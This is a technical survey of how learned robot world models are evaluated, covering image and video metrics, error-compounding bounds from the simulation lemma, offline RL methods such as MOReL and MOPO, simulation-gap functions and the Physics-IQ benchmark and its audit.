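# Measuring how well learned environments match physical reality and where they stop being reliable

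## What a learned environment is and what has to be measured

A learned environment is a model that predicts how a scene will change, given its present state and an action. Developers train it on recordings, such as robot video paired with the commands the robot received. Because the predictions depend on the action, an agent can act in the model much as it would in reality, and developers use it to train or test robots, vehicles and other machines without running the hardware. Most researchers call it a "world model", but that term also covers much else. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (Physical Intelligence Team, Shanghai AI Laboratory, 2026) found no consensus on what a world model is. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated?* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) counted at least six kinds of object under the label, from video predictors to engines for synthetic training data.

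Learned environments are appealing mainly because they save time and labor. A physical trial ties up a robot, and someone has to reset the scene after each attempt. Conventional simulators, in which engineers write the physics by hand, avoid this but need a digital copy of every object, and soft or liquid things are hard to copy. A learned environment needs recordings instead. But nobody wrote gravity or friction into it, so researchers have to measure whether it has learned them.

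Suppose a robot arm must put a cup on a shelf. The arm follows a policy, the rule or network that chooses its actions from what it observes. Its developers have two versions of the policy and want to know which is better and how often each will succeed. Instead of running hundreds of trials, they give a video model one set of real images from the robot's cameras, and the model predicts what those cameras would record as the arm moves. The Gemini Robotics Team (2025) built such a system in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They fine-tuned Google's video generator Veo 2 on robot recordings to predict four camera views of a two-armed robot from a sequence of planned poses.

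### How a test runs

The policy receives the starting images and the instruction, and returns a short burst of actions. The video model predicts the images that would follow, and the policy uses them in place of camera images to choose its next actions. This repeats until time runs out. Only the starting images are real. The resulting sequence of predictions, made by feeding the model's own outputs back into it, is called a rollout. The test is closed loop because the policy's actions affect the predictions, which in turn affect its next actions. Afterwards a person, or a vision-language model judge (a model that reads images and text), checks the video to decide whether the cup ended up on the shelf. The Gemini Robotics Team ran 80 scene-instruction combinations this way, with eight-second rollouts and human graders.

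An open-loop test is simpler and involves no policy. The model starts from a real history and receives a recorded series of actions, and evaluators compare its predictions with the recorded outcome. According to Yu and colleagues, many models look strong in open loop but degrade sharply in closed loop. This happens because errors carry forward. If the model draws the cup a centimetre too far to the left, the next prediction starts from that mistake and the policy also reaches a centimetre too far to the left, which may take the arm somewhere the recordings don't cover. Theory puts a bound on how far such errors can grow. Evidence that links prediction to action is scarce. *Do World Models Make Better Robots?* (Jena, Wanaskar and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 160 benchmarks, of which 113 score a policy's success in some environment, 43 score predictions without executing anything, and four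 turn predictions into executed actions.

### Physical validity, transfer and competence region

Evaluators measure three separate properties of a learned environment. Physical validity is how closely its predictions agree with what physically happens, for stated quantities and conditions. For example, evaluators can check whether the cup slips when the gripper closes too near the rim, and whether it falls as fast as a real cup. Transfer is the degree to which a result obtained in the learned environment holds in the real world, such as whether the policy that performs better in the video model also performs better on the robot. The competence region is the set of conditions in which evaluators have shown that the model meets a stated accuracy. For the cup, the region specifies which cups, shelves and arm movements are covered, and for how many seconds.

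A model can do well on one of these and badly on another. Suppose the gripper closes beside the cup and comes up empty, but in the generated video the cup rises with it and lands on the shelf. The images may be sharp and the arm may move exactly as commanded, yet the physics is wrong at the moment that decides the trial. Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026) call this an interaction hallucination in *ProWorld*. In *Point Dynamics as Proxy for Robotic World Models*, An, Liu and colleagues (2026) show a similar error in clips from DROID, a large collection of robot recordings, where a released cup rises with the open gripper. These errors seem to begin at contact. In the rollouts of *RoboWorld* (2026), the scene is typically stable until the robot begins to handle an object, which may then disintegrate or change shape.

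Invented successes inflate the scores of weak policies most, because those policies fail most often. *DreamTrue* (2026) compared generated outcomes with those of a conventional simulator for four policies on three two-armed tasks. On the line fitted to the baseline predictions, a policy with a true success rate of 10 percent would appear to succeed about 18 percent of the time, while one at 90 percent would appear to succeed about 91 percent of the time. A developer who only wants to rank the two cup policies might never notice this inflation, but it would badly mislead one who wants to know whether the worse policy is safe to try on glassware.

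A video model can also get the physics wrong and still rank policies correctly. Suppose it makes every cup more slippery than it really is. Both policies then drop more cups than they would in reality, but the better one may still come out ahead. Li, Hsu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation*, tested something close to this in SIMPLER, a suite of simulated scenes. They varied the mass of an empty drink can, the friction of the gripper and the friction in the joints of a cabinet. Success rates moved by up to 15 percent, and the simulated scores still tracked the real ones. Because SIMPLER's scenes are built by hand, this result applies to learned environments only by analogy.

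Nothing guarantees this. If one policy grips the cup firmly around the body and the other hooks it loosely by the handle, extra slipperiness hurts the loose grip far more, and the order can flip. *AutoEval* (2025), which automated trials on physical robots, reports that the remaining gaps between SIMPLER and reality affect policies to different degrees and can make the two rankings differ.

### The general measures

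Most published results use the same few scores. Mean squared error (MSE) is the average squared difference between predicted and recorded values across pixels or coordinates. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR) puts MSE on a logarithmic scale. With pixel values between 0 and 1, PSNR = 10 log₁₀(1/MSE), so a tenfold drop in MSE adds 10 decibels. The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares brightness, contrast and local structure. Higher is better for both PSNR and SSIM.

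Learned perceptual image patch similarity (LPIPS) measures the distance between two images, so lower is better. Both images pass through a network trained to classify photographs, and the score is a weighted sum of the differences between the network's internal activations for the two (*AEROBLADE*, 2024). *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* (2018), which introduced LPIPS, found that such activations match human judgements of similarity far better than PSNR or SSIM do.

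Fréchet video distance (FVD) compares two collections of videos rather than two images. A network trained to recognise actions turns each video into a list of numbers, and the evaluator fits a Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the real collection and another to the generated one. With means μ and covariances Σ, and with r for real and g for generated, Lee and Kim (2026), in *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?*, give a formula for the distance that simplifies to

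$$\mathrm{FD} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_r + \mathrm{Tr}\,\Sigma_g - 2\,\mathrm{Tr}\sqrt{\Sigma_r \Sigma_g}.$$

The first term grows when the two collections differ on average, the rest when they differ in spread.

For success rates, evaluators plot each policy's predicted rate against its real one. The Pearson correlation measures how closely the points follow a straight line, from −1 to 1. Rank correlation, usually Spearman's, applies the same calculation to the policies' ranks. The mean maximum rank violation weights each misordering by the real performance gap. A constant bias in the predictions changes none of these scores. Wang and colleagues had a Pearson correlation of 0.93 between generated and real success rates before they added failed grasps to the training data, but their fitted line gave a policy that always fails in reality a generated success rate of about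 18 percent. Adding the failures raised the correlation only to 0.95 but lowered that rate to about 11 percent.

### Why a good image score is weak evidence of correct motion

PSNR, SSIM and LPIPS compare whole frames, and most of a robot video is table, wall and arm. A frame that wrongly shows the cup on the floor can therefore score better than one that correctly shows it on the shelf but slightly blurs the wallpaper. Suppose the cup covers 1 percent of the image and the model puts it in the wrong place. About 2 percent of the pixels are then wrong, because the errors cover both where the cup is and where it should be. If each of these pixels is off by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1 and the rest are perfect, the mean squared error is 0.0018 and the PSNR is about 27.4 decibels. That is higher than the 26.75 decibels that the better of the two video generators tested by An and colleagues reached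 with their full method.

Their experiments show the same thing. When they gave that generator a rendering of the moving arm instead of numerical commands, the arm's position error fell by 62 percent and PSNR rose by 2.4 decibels. When they then added a simulation of how points in the scene respond to the arm, the error in object motion fell from 5.13 to 4.69 pixels, but PSNR rose by only 0.06 decibels and LPIPS stayed at 0.045. They could detect this improvement only by tracking points on the moving objects in both videos and measuring the distance between the tracks. *RoboAlign-R1* (2026) pursues the same goal with less effort by computing the usual scores only inside a mask of the moving region.

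FVD does not pair each generated video with the action that should have produced it, so a collection of plausible cup videos can score well even if the cups respond to the wrong commands. It is also rather insensitive to motion. In *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance*, Ge and colleagues (2024) heavily corrupted the timing of videos and found that the distance rose only slightly. They traced this insensitivity to the action-recognition network that supplies FVD's features, and found that features from newer self-supervised video models reduced it.

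Whole models can also rank differently on visual quality and accuracy of motion. In the benchmark *WorldArena* (2026), the commercial generators Veo 3.1 and Wan 2.6 scored highest on visual quality. In *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), models built for robots beat both by more than a factor of three on trajectory accuracy. Image scores are still useful for detecting gross faults, but a poor score does not disqualify a model. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) notes that limited realism need not rule out using a model for planning or testing policies.

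### Valid for what, and where

Anyone who calls a learned environment valid must therefore specify the use, quantity and conditions for which it is valid. Yu and colleagues propose that developers declare these in advance in a "decision contract", which specifies the family of tasks, the class of policies, the form of the actions, the length of the rollout and the intended use. Choosing between two cup policies requires only that the environment rank them correctly. The Gemini Robotics Team's system would be good enough for this, because it ranked eight policies accurately, although its predicted success rates were lower than the real ones. Deciding whether the arm is reliable enough for a kitchen requires an accurate success rate.

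Finding out why a policy fails requires even more from a learned environment. In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) ran five policies in seven learned environments and in RoboTwin, a conventional simulator used as the reference. The learned environment that best tracked success rates had a correlation of 0.597 with the reference on that measure, but only 0.052 on the stage of the task at which the policies failed. Repeat runs of the reference agreed with each other at 0.942 and 0.903, so chance explains little of the gap. A developer relying on that environment might work on how the arm places the cup when the fault is in the grasp.

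Training a policy inside the model requires the most accuracy from it, because training reinforces whatever earns reward. If the model shows a cup being lifted after a missed grasp, the policy may learn to miss. Yu and colleagues point out that agreement between the model and reality on a fixed set of policies gives limited protection against this, since training can push a policy into situations that none of those policies reached.

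The conditions under which someone wants to rely on a model matter as much as the use, and they may differ from those under which it was tested. A condition is out-of-distribution when it differs from the model's training data in some respect, which must be stated. The Gemini Robotics Team tested four such changes: a coloured cloth behind the objects, a small toy as a distraction, a large toy, and a new object to handle. They generated the altered scenes, rebuilt them physically and ran their best policy in both. The learned environment ranked the four changes by difficulty in nearly the same order as the physical tests. But a scene can be new to the policy and familiar to the learned environment, or the reverse. The team chose toys and objects that were missing from the *policies'* training data, while Veo 2 had been trained on a vast amount of general video before it was trained on robot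 data.

A model's accuracy in one condition may reveal little about its accuracy in a similar one. Zhang and colleagues show this with pairs of similar scenes between which a policy's success drops sharply. The model Ctrl-World identified the harder scene in 76 percent of pairs that differed in the size of an object, but in only 36 percent of those that differed in its orientation. In one case, turning a bottle by 20 degrees took a policy from always succeeding to always failing. Four of the seven models predicted an improvement, and the two that predicted a decline put it at 20 percentage points. Testing the cup task with large and small cups, all with the handle facing the arm, would therefore give no grounds for trusting the model when the handle points away. Likewise, testing a model on eight-second rollouts gives little reason to trust it on a task that takes a minute.

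### The kinds of evidence

Theory comes first because it relates errors in single predictions to errors in whole rollouts and in the estimated value of a policy. Comparisons with filmed and measured experiments, direct tests of physical laws, and ratings by human or automated judges then provide evidence about physical validity. Paired trials, which run the same policy from matching conditions in the learned environment and in reality, measure transfer, and statistical methods can turn their results into bounds on real performance. Researchers map the competence region by withholding part of the world from training, checking whether a model's stated uncertainty rises where its errors do, and altering scenes to search for failures. The last topics are experience with learned environments in service and the rules engineers and regulators use to decide when to trust a simulation.

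## What theory says about prediction errors

A model's small errors at each step can add up to a large error over a whole task. Given an upper limit on the error of a single step, theory can provide one for the whole task. Most of the results come from reinforcement learning, in which an agent improves its policy by trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. They assume that the world is a Markov decision process, in which the agent takes an action, receives a reward and moves to another state, with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the action.

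The value of a policy is the total reward it earns on average, with later rewards counting for less. A reward t steps ahead is multiplied by γᵗ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. If every reward lies between 0 and 1, no value can exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ). Suppose the cup arm earns 1 for each step it holds the cup. With γ = 0.99, a policy that never drops the cup has a value of 100.

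### The simulation lemma

The basic result is the simulation lemma, which goes back to a paper on exploration, Kearns and Singh's *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (2002). It compares a policy's value in reality, V, with its value in the model, V̂. The lemma measures the model's one-step error by total variation, the largest difference between the model's probability and the true probability of any set of next states. If the cup slips with probability 0.03 in reality and 0.02 in the model, and everything else agrees, the total variation is 0.01. The lemma assumes that the total variation is at most ε for every state and action, and that the model has the rewards right.

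The value of a state is the immediate reward plus γ times the average value of the next state. Write P for the real probabilities of the next state s′ and P̂ for the model's:

$$V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')], \qquad \hat V(s) = r(s) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[\hat V(s')].$$

Subtracting the second equation from the first cancels the rewards. Adding and subtracting γ𝔼[V(s′)] under the model's probabilities then splits the difference in two:

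$$V(s) - \hat V(s) = \gamma\big(\mathbb{E}_{P}[V(s')] - \mathbb{E}_{\hat P}[V(s')]\big) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat P}\big[V(s') - \hat V(s')\big].$$

The first part is the damage from this step's misprediction. The model misplaces at most ε of the probability, and no two states differ in value by more than 1/(1−γ), so this part is at most γε/(1−γ). The second part is the error carried back from later steps. If D is the largest gap between V and V̂ at any state, this part is at most γD. Therefore D ≤ γε/(1−γ) + γD, and solving for D gives

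$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

With γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.001, the two values differ by at most 9.9 out of a possible 100. With ε = 0.01, the limit is 99, which rules out almost nothing. A discount of 0.99 makes about 100 steps matter, so even a model that misplaces only 1 percent of the probability at each step can accumulate a large error.

Part of this weakness lies in the proof. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the recursion charges the model a fresh ε at every step, so that in the end it has misplaced more probability than there is. They track instead how far the real and predicted distributions still overlap. At least a fraction 1−ε of the overlap survives each step, which leads to the bound

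$$|V(s) - \hat V(s)| \le \frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For the two cases above, this bound is 9.0 and 49.7. It cannot be tightened without further assumptions, because one simple case reaches it exactly. In that case, the real arm holds the cup forever, but the arm in the model drops it with probability ε at each step and never picks it up again. With ε = 0.01, a flawless policy's value in the model is about half its true value.

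Lobel and Parr show that a policy trained to be the best in the model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the bound on value error, since the model may overvalue the trained policy and undervalue the best real one.

### How errors grow along a rollout

Total variation ignores how far apart two outcomes are. If the model predicts that a cup lands a millimetre from where it really does, the total variation is 1 because the two outcomes differ, and it would also be 1 if the model had put the cup across the room. *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Asadi, Misra and Littman, 2018) therefore uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. For the cup that is off by a millimetre, the Wasserstein distance is one millimetre.

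Their bound needs a second quantity, the Lipschitz constant K, which is the largest factor by which one step can stretch the distance between two states. Let Δ be the largest one-step error. After n steps the total error consists of the previous error, stretched by at most K, and a new error of at most Δ. Repeating the argument back to the first step gives

$$\delta(n) \le \Delta\,(1 + K + K^2 + \dots + K^{n-1}).$$

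With a one-step error of 1 millimetre and K = 0.9, the total error over a 50-step rollout stays below 10 millimetres because each step shrinks old errors. At K = 1 the total can reach 50 millimetres, and at K = 1.1 it can reach 1.16 metres. K can be either the model's constant or the real world's, so the smaller one sets the limit. *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026) derives the same three patterns of growth for models that predict a compressed internal state instead of images.

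When errors grow geometrically, improving a model's initial accuracy only slightly extends how long its predictions stay usable. *Certified World Models* (2026) gives a formula in which the usable length of a rollout rises only with the logarithm of the initial accuracy. If errors grow by 10 percent per step, a model that starts out ten times more accurate stays within the same tolerance for about 24 more steps. Fresh observations help more because each one resets the error.

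The bound of Asadi and colleagues applies to a fixed sequence of actions, as in an open-loop test. In closed loop, K must describe the model and the policy together. A policy that steers the gripper back towards the cup shrinks deviations, while one that overreacts to them increases K. Contact is the worst case for any policy because a tiny difference in position can greatly change the outcome. An error of two millimetres to the side, for example, can make a gripper miss the cup altogether. *PlayWorld* (2026) reports that in tasks with much contact, small modelling errors quickly turn into hallucinated rollouts, which make the ranking of policies inconsistent.

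Jiang (2024), in *A Note on Loss Functions and Error Compounding in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, argues that the real problem is how models are trained, rather than the accumulation of errors. In the simulation lemma, the error as a share of the maximum value grows only in proportion to the number of steps that matter, and almost no method that learns from single transitions can do better. But many models are trained to minimise the squared difference between predicted and actual states, often pixel by pixel. A small squared difference does not imply a small total variation. A frame in which the cup overlaps the gripper by a few pixels has a tiny squared error, yet it shows something physically impossible, and the model must make its next prediction from that frame. Jiang cites earlier experiments in which models of raw pixels produced such impossible scenes and their errors then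 built up badly.

On this account, squared error is good enough when a policy's value changes smoothly with the state, as it does in many classical control problems. The value does not change smoothly when a cup is at the edge of a shelf, where a centimetre's difference in position can determine whether it falls.

### Why a good average on recordings is not enough

The lemma as derived above requires the model to be accurate everywhere, though it doesn't need to. Jiang gives a version that counts errors only at the states and actions the policy reaches, weighted by how often it reaches them. Evaluators usually measure the average error on recorded data instead, which can be very different from this weighted average.

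Suppose that 1 percent of the recorded transitions are missed grasps, and that the model always predicts that the cup rises after a miss but is otherwise perfect. Its average total variation on the recordings is 0.01. If half of a clumsier policy's transitions are missed grasps, the model's average error for that policy is 0.5. The coverage constant limits how much the error can grow. It is the largest ratio between how often the policy visits any state-action pair and how often the recordings contain that pair. Here it is 50, so the policy's average error can be up to 50 times the recorded average. If the policy reaches a state that is missing from the recordings, the constant is infinite and the recordings give no bound on the error.

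*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2012) gives an example in which engineers fit a model to helicopter flights close to the desired path and use it to build a controller. The controller then takes the helicopter into regions where the model is inaccurate, and the helicopter flies badly.

Training a policy inside the model can make the mismatch worse. Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, note that a model can be 99 percent accurate on average and still fail on one crucial transition, which a policy may learn to visit repeatedly. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* lists several remedies for such errors and concludes that none eliminates them.

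Dann and colleagues propose training the model against an opponent. The opponent searches for the policy whose value in the model differs most from its value in reality, and training adjusts the model to shrink that difference. They prove that the search is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem in which the reward is an estimate of the model's one-step error. In their experiments, the method cut prediction error by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2 in the regions that mattered to the policy. The method requires new real data from the places the opponent finds.

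### Keeping a policy inside the known region

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed set of recordings, so no new data can correct the policy when it reaches situations the recordings don't cover. Two methods from 2020 formally define the region where the model is reliable and make the model pessimistic outside that region.

Kidambi, Netrapalli and colleagues (2020), in *MOReL*, draw a hard line. They call a state and action "known" if someone can guarantee that the model's total variation there is at most α, and "unknown" otherwise. An action may therefore count as unknown even though the model happens to predict it correctly. Whenever a policy takes an unknown action, the model sends it to an extra state, HALT, where it stays and collects a penalty forever. Let rewards lie between −R and R, let the penalty be −R per step, and suppose the model has the starting conditions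 right. The policy's value J in reality and its value Ĵ in the pessimistic model then satisfy

$$J - \frac{2\gamma R\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} - \frac{2R}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{T}] \;\le\; \hat J \;\le\; J + \frac{2\gamma R\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where T is the number of steps before the policy, running in reality, first takes an unknown action.

The right-hand side matters for safety because it limits how much the pessimistic model can overrate a policy to a term that shrinks with α, wherever the policy goes. The model can underrate a policy much more, depending on how soon the policy leaves the known region. With γ = 0.99 and R = 1, leaving after 300 steps adds about 10 to the possible underestimate, and leaving after 10 steps adds about 180, on a scale that runs from −100 to 100. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that if the best policy spends part of its time in situations the recordings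 lack, in some cases every offline method falls short of it by nearly as much as MOReL might.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, use a sliding scale. They let the policy go anywhere but subtract a penalty from its reward:

$$\tilde r(s,a) = r(s,a) - \lambda\,u(s,a).$$

Here u(s,a) estimates the model's error for that state and action. If u is never smaller than the true error and λ is large enough, no policy's penalised value in the model exceeds its real value. The real value of the policy that scores best under the penalty also falls short of any other policy's by at most 2λ times the total u that the other policy accumulates in the model. Because nothing ends the episode, a policy can take a few risky steps and come back.

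Both guarantees depend on a reliable error bound, and neither method has one in practice. Kidambi and colleagues train four models from different random starting points and label an action unknown when the models' predictions differ by more than a tuned threshold, but all four predictions can be similar and still be wrong. For u, the MOPO team uses the largest spread that any model in a similar group predicts for its own output, and acknowledges that this estimator has no theoretical guarantee. They also choose λ by hand. With γ = 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, the theoretical value of λ for total variation is 99, so an error of 0.01 would subtract 0.99 from a step's reward, which is at most 1.

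The methods still worked fairly well in tests, although the tests used a conventional physics simulator in place of reality and the states were short lists of joint positions and speeds. MOReL matched or beat the best earlier results on most of 20 combinations of simulated body and dataset, and its pessimistic model never overestimated a policy's true performance by much. Without the pessimism, policies often improved for a few hundred rounds of training and then got worse. Performance also depended heavily on the choice of recordings. For a simulated four-legged "ant", MOReL scored 3,663 with data from a partly trained policy and 1,001 with data from a random one.

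MOPO learned to make a simulated cheetah jump from recordings of it learning to run. It scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for the method it builds on, which has no penalty. But on one set of recordings of a one-legged hopper, MOPO scored 24 and the unpenalised method scored 56, though the unpenalised method's results varied widely between runs. *Uncertainty-Aware Robotic World Model Makes Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Work* (2025) later used a variant of MOPO that keeps the penalty to train policies for real robots.

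### Bounding the gap at each state and action

A simulation-gap function replaces the single ε with a separate limit for every state and action. *Towards Mitigating Sim2Real Gaps* (2024) developed such functions for systems without randomness, and Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap (2026), in *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions*, extended them to random ones. The 2026 work starts from simple equations f for a machine's motion and a detailed simulator f̂ that stands in for reality. It looks for a function g such that

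$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_w[\hat f_i(x,u,w)] - f_i(x,u)\,\big| \le g_i(x,u)$$

for every state x, command u and coordinate i, where w is the simulator's randomness.

To find g, Sangeerth and colleagues choose sample states so that every possible state lies within a small distance of one of them. They run each command many times in the simulator from each sample state and average the results. By Chebyshev's inequality, the chance that the average of N runs is off by more than a tolerance δ is at most M/(Nδ²), where M is an upper limit on the variance. An optimiser then finds the lowest function of a chosen form, such as a polynomial, that lies above every measured gap plus the tolerance. To cover the states between samples, they add a second tolerance and a margin equal to the sampling distance times a Lipschitz constant.

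The guarantee therefore assumes that the variance is bounded and that nothing changes abruptly between neighbouring sample states. The team estimates both limits from data, then designs a controller that treats g as a disturbance to withstand.

They tested this in the Gazebo simulator on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that had to reach a target among obstacles. The robot hit an obstacle in 44 of 1,000 runs with a controller based on the earlier, non-random gap function, and hit none with the new controller, which had a stated guarantee of 95.95 percent. Collecting the data took 8.7 hours.

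The guarantee is weaker than it looks because it covers the robot's average path, not any single run. The proof also applies Chebyshev's inequality to one state and command at a time, which does not establish that the limit holds for all of them at once. The published settings do not reproduce the 95.95 percent either. With a variance limit of 0.007, a tolerance of 0.01 and 1,000 runs, the formula gives a failure probability of 0.07, but the paper lists 0.0028, so at least one of these numbers is probably a misprint.

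Applying the method to a learned environment would mean replacing the equations with the learned model and Gazebo with real trials. Sangeerth and colleagues leave measurement against real data to future work, and the method would take impractically long for anything complicated. Sangeerth and Jagtap (2025) used a neural network for g in *Quantification of Sim2Real Gap via Neural Simulation Gap Function* and needed about a day and a half for a robot whose state has just two coordinates. With 100 sample points per coordinate, two coordinates require 10,000 sample states. A two-armed robot with 14 joints would require 10²⁸, not counting the coordinates needed to describe the cup.

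### What nobody can measure for a video model

Almost none of the quantities in these bounds can be measured for a model that predicts video. Finding the total variation for one state and action would take many real trials from exactly the same state, and a recording contains only one. Even with many trials, sensor noise makes every camera frame unique, so real and generated frames would never match exactly, and comparing them directly would give a total variation of 1. The ε in the lemma is also a maximum over all states and actions, which no finite number of tests can establish without assuming smoothness. A camera image also doesn't fully determine the state, since a full cup and an empty one can look identical.

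Changing the form of the lemma doesn't solve this problem. Jiang's version weights errors by how often the policy visits each state in reality, which is unknown until the policy is run there. The version behind MOPO uses visits in the model instead, which can be counted, but it requires the policy's real-world value at each state. *Validate the Dream Before You Trust Its Verdict* (2026), which proposes a certification standard for learned simulators, argues that a certificate should cover how the model responds to the actions the tested policy selects, and that no single real-world reference exists for checking this in one step.

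A model with a loose bound can still be good. The lemma gives the bound for the worst model with a given ε, and another model with the same ε may get every value right. Dann and colleagues give the example of a room with a television showing static. A model that leaves out the static predicts the images very poorly but gives every policy its correct value, because the static doesn't affect any reward. The TurtleBot bound is also loose, allowing a position error of about 0.11 per step when, according to its own equations, the robot moves only 0.01 per step at top speed. Even with this loose bound, the robot never crashed.

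The same goes for ranking two cup policies. If each value may be off by 9.9, the lemma guarantees their order only when their values in the model are more than 19.8 apart. A model whose errors lower both values about equally, as the too-slippery cups might, can rank the policies correctly even when their values are much closer. Only a comparison with real outcomes can show whether a given model ranks them correctly.

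## Comparing predictions with filmed and measured experiments

One way to compare a model with reality is to film a real event, show the model the beginning, and check the continuation it generates against what happened. This doesn't require writing down equations or running a robot. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of this kind called Physics-IQ, which developers of video models now often use to report progress.

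Physics-IQ has 66 scenarios, such as a chain of dominoes with a rubber duck in the middle, a kettlebell landing on a pillow, and a burning match going into a glass of water. Solid objects are the subject of 38 scenarios and fluids of 15, and the rest cover optics, heat and magnetism. The team staged each scenario twice and filmed it with three fixed cameras, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds and must predict the last five. A model that accepts only a single image gets the final frame of the first three seconds, which the team chose by hand. In the domino scenario, the first domino has tipped in that frame but has not yet touched the second. Most models also get a text description of the scene that does not reveal the outcome.

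The models in Physics-IQ receive no actions, so the benchmark tests only part of what a learned environment has to do. It can show whether a dropped cup falls correctly, but not whether it responds correctly to a gripper.

### Scoring the continuation

Software first marks the pixels in each frame that differ noticeably from the background to make a black-and-white mask of where things are moving. Three of the four measures compare the real and generated masks by intersection over union (IoU), the area where both show motion divided by the area where at least one does. If the real motion covers 1,000 pixels, the generated motion covers 800, and the two overlap on 600, the IoU is 600/1,200, or 0.5.

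- Spatial IoU compares all the places where anything moved at any time.
- Spatiotemporal IoU compares the masks frame by frame and averages the results. A ball that takes the right path half a second late does well on spatial IoU and badly on this.
- Weighted spatial IoU also counts how long each place was in motion. It adds up the smaller of the two values at every pixel and divides by the sum of the larger ones. This separates a pendulum, which sweeps the same area repeatedly, from a ball that crosses it once.

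The fourth measure is the mean squared error between the pixels of the two videos. It catches faults that the masks miss, such as an object changing colour.

Two real takes of the same event do not match perfectly. When Motamed and colleagues compared the second takes with the first, the three overlaps averaged 0.678, 0.535 and 0.577, and the pixel error was 0.002. They treat these values as the ceiling. The original Physics-IQ score divides each of a model's average overlaps by the matching ceiling, averages the three ratios, and subtracts the amount by which the model's pixel error exceeds that of the real takes. A score of 100 percent means the generated videos resemble the first take as closely as the second take does.

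The first Physics-IQ results are now mainly of historical interest. The team tested six video generators, two of them in two versions. A version of Google's VideoPoet that saw several frames scored highest, at 29.5 percent, and OpenAI's Sora scored lowest, at 10.0 percent. Yet Sora's videos looked the most real, because when the team showed the language model Gemini 1.5 Pro a real and a generated video of the same scenario, it picked out Sora's only 55.6 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50. Across the eight versions, the correlation between realism and Physics-IQ score was −0.46 and not statistically significant.

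Motamed and colleagues conclude that realism and physical understanding are unrelated, but eight data points are too few to establish this. With so few, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 in size to be significant. A safer conclusion is that a realistic video can be physically wrong. In one video from Runway's Gen 3, every frame looked good, but a candle appeared from nowhere when the match touched the water. Sora scored low partly because its videos often cut to another view, and a cut or a moving camera registers as motion almost everywhere in the frame.

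### What the audit changed

*Physics-IQ Verified* (Rädsch, Asano and colleagues, June 2026) reports an audit of the Physics-IQ test in which two of its original authors took part. The team found faults in the prompts, recordings and scoring formula, and revised 57.6 percent of the 198 samples used to score models.

The auditors rewrote 34.8 percent of the text descriptions. Some were wrong, such as one that described a paintbrush turning on a rotating platform when only the brush turned. Others did not make clear which actions had already happened, or left out something that affects the outcome. In one scenario, a tennis ball rolls out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, but the original text did not indicate the ball's speed or that it would reach the duck. The auditors' standard is that a person who reads the prompt and sees the first frame should be able to predict the outcome with confidence,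 without the prompt giving it away. They also adapted the wording to each developer's guidelines and described the fixed camera more fully.

Motion unrelated to the event under study appeared in 29.8 percent of the recordings. For instance, the tools that released falling objects kept moving afterwards and could take up more of the masks than the objects did. The auditors froze the affected pixels, either in part of the frame or in the whole frame once the event was over. According to Anates Labs, which published the revised dataset, this changed 27.1 percent of the frames that contain motion.

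The old formula divided averages over the whole dataset. An event whose two takes overlapped little could therefore add little to the score, however well a model predicted it, while an event with closely matching takes could add more than its share. Pixel error hardly counted. In the first results it cost even Sora, which had the largest error, only about 3 points out of 100. The new formula scores each sample separately:

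$$s = \frac{1}{4}\left[\min\!\left(1, \frac{r_{\mathrm{MSE}}}{v_{\mathrm{MSE}}}\right) + \sum_{k=1}^{3} \min\!\left(1, \frac{v_k}{r_k}\right)\right]$$

Here v compares the generated video with the first take, r compares the second take with the first, and k runs over the three overlaps. Suppose the overlaps are 0.30, 0.20 and 0.15 for a generated video and 0.60, 0.50 and 0.50 for the two real takes. Suppose also that the pixel error is 0.02 for the generated video and 0.01 for the second take. The four ratios are then 0.5, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, so the sample scores 0.425. The old formula gives 0.39 for this sample alone. If the generated video's pixel error doubled to 0.04, the new score would fall to about 0.36, while the old one would fall only to 0.37.

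Rädsch and colleagues ran six models that start from a single image, four times each, under the old and new versions of the test. The average scores, out of 100, were as follows.

| Model | Original test | Audited test |
|---|---|---|
| Wan 2.2 | 35.4 | 32.2 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 32.9 | 34.8 |
| HunyuanVideo 1.5 | 29.7 | 33.4 |
| P-Video | 22.5 | 25.3 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 21.7 | 29.1 |
| Sora 2 | 12.7 | 26.5 |

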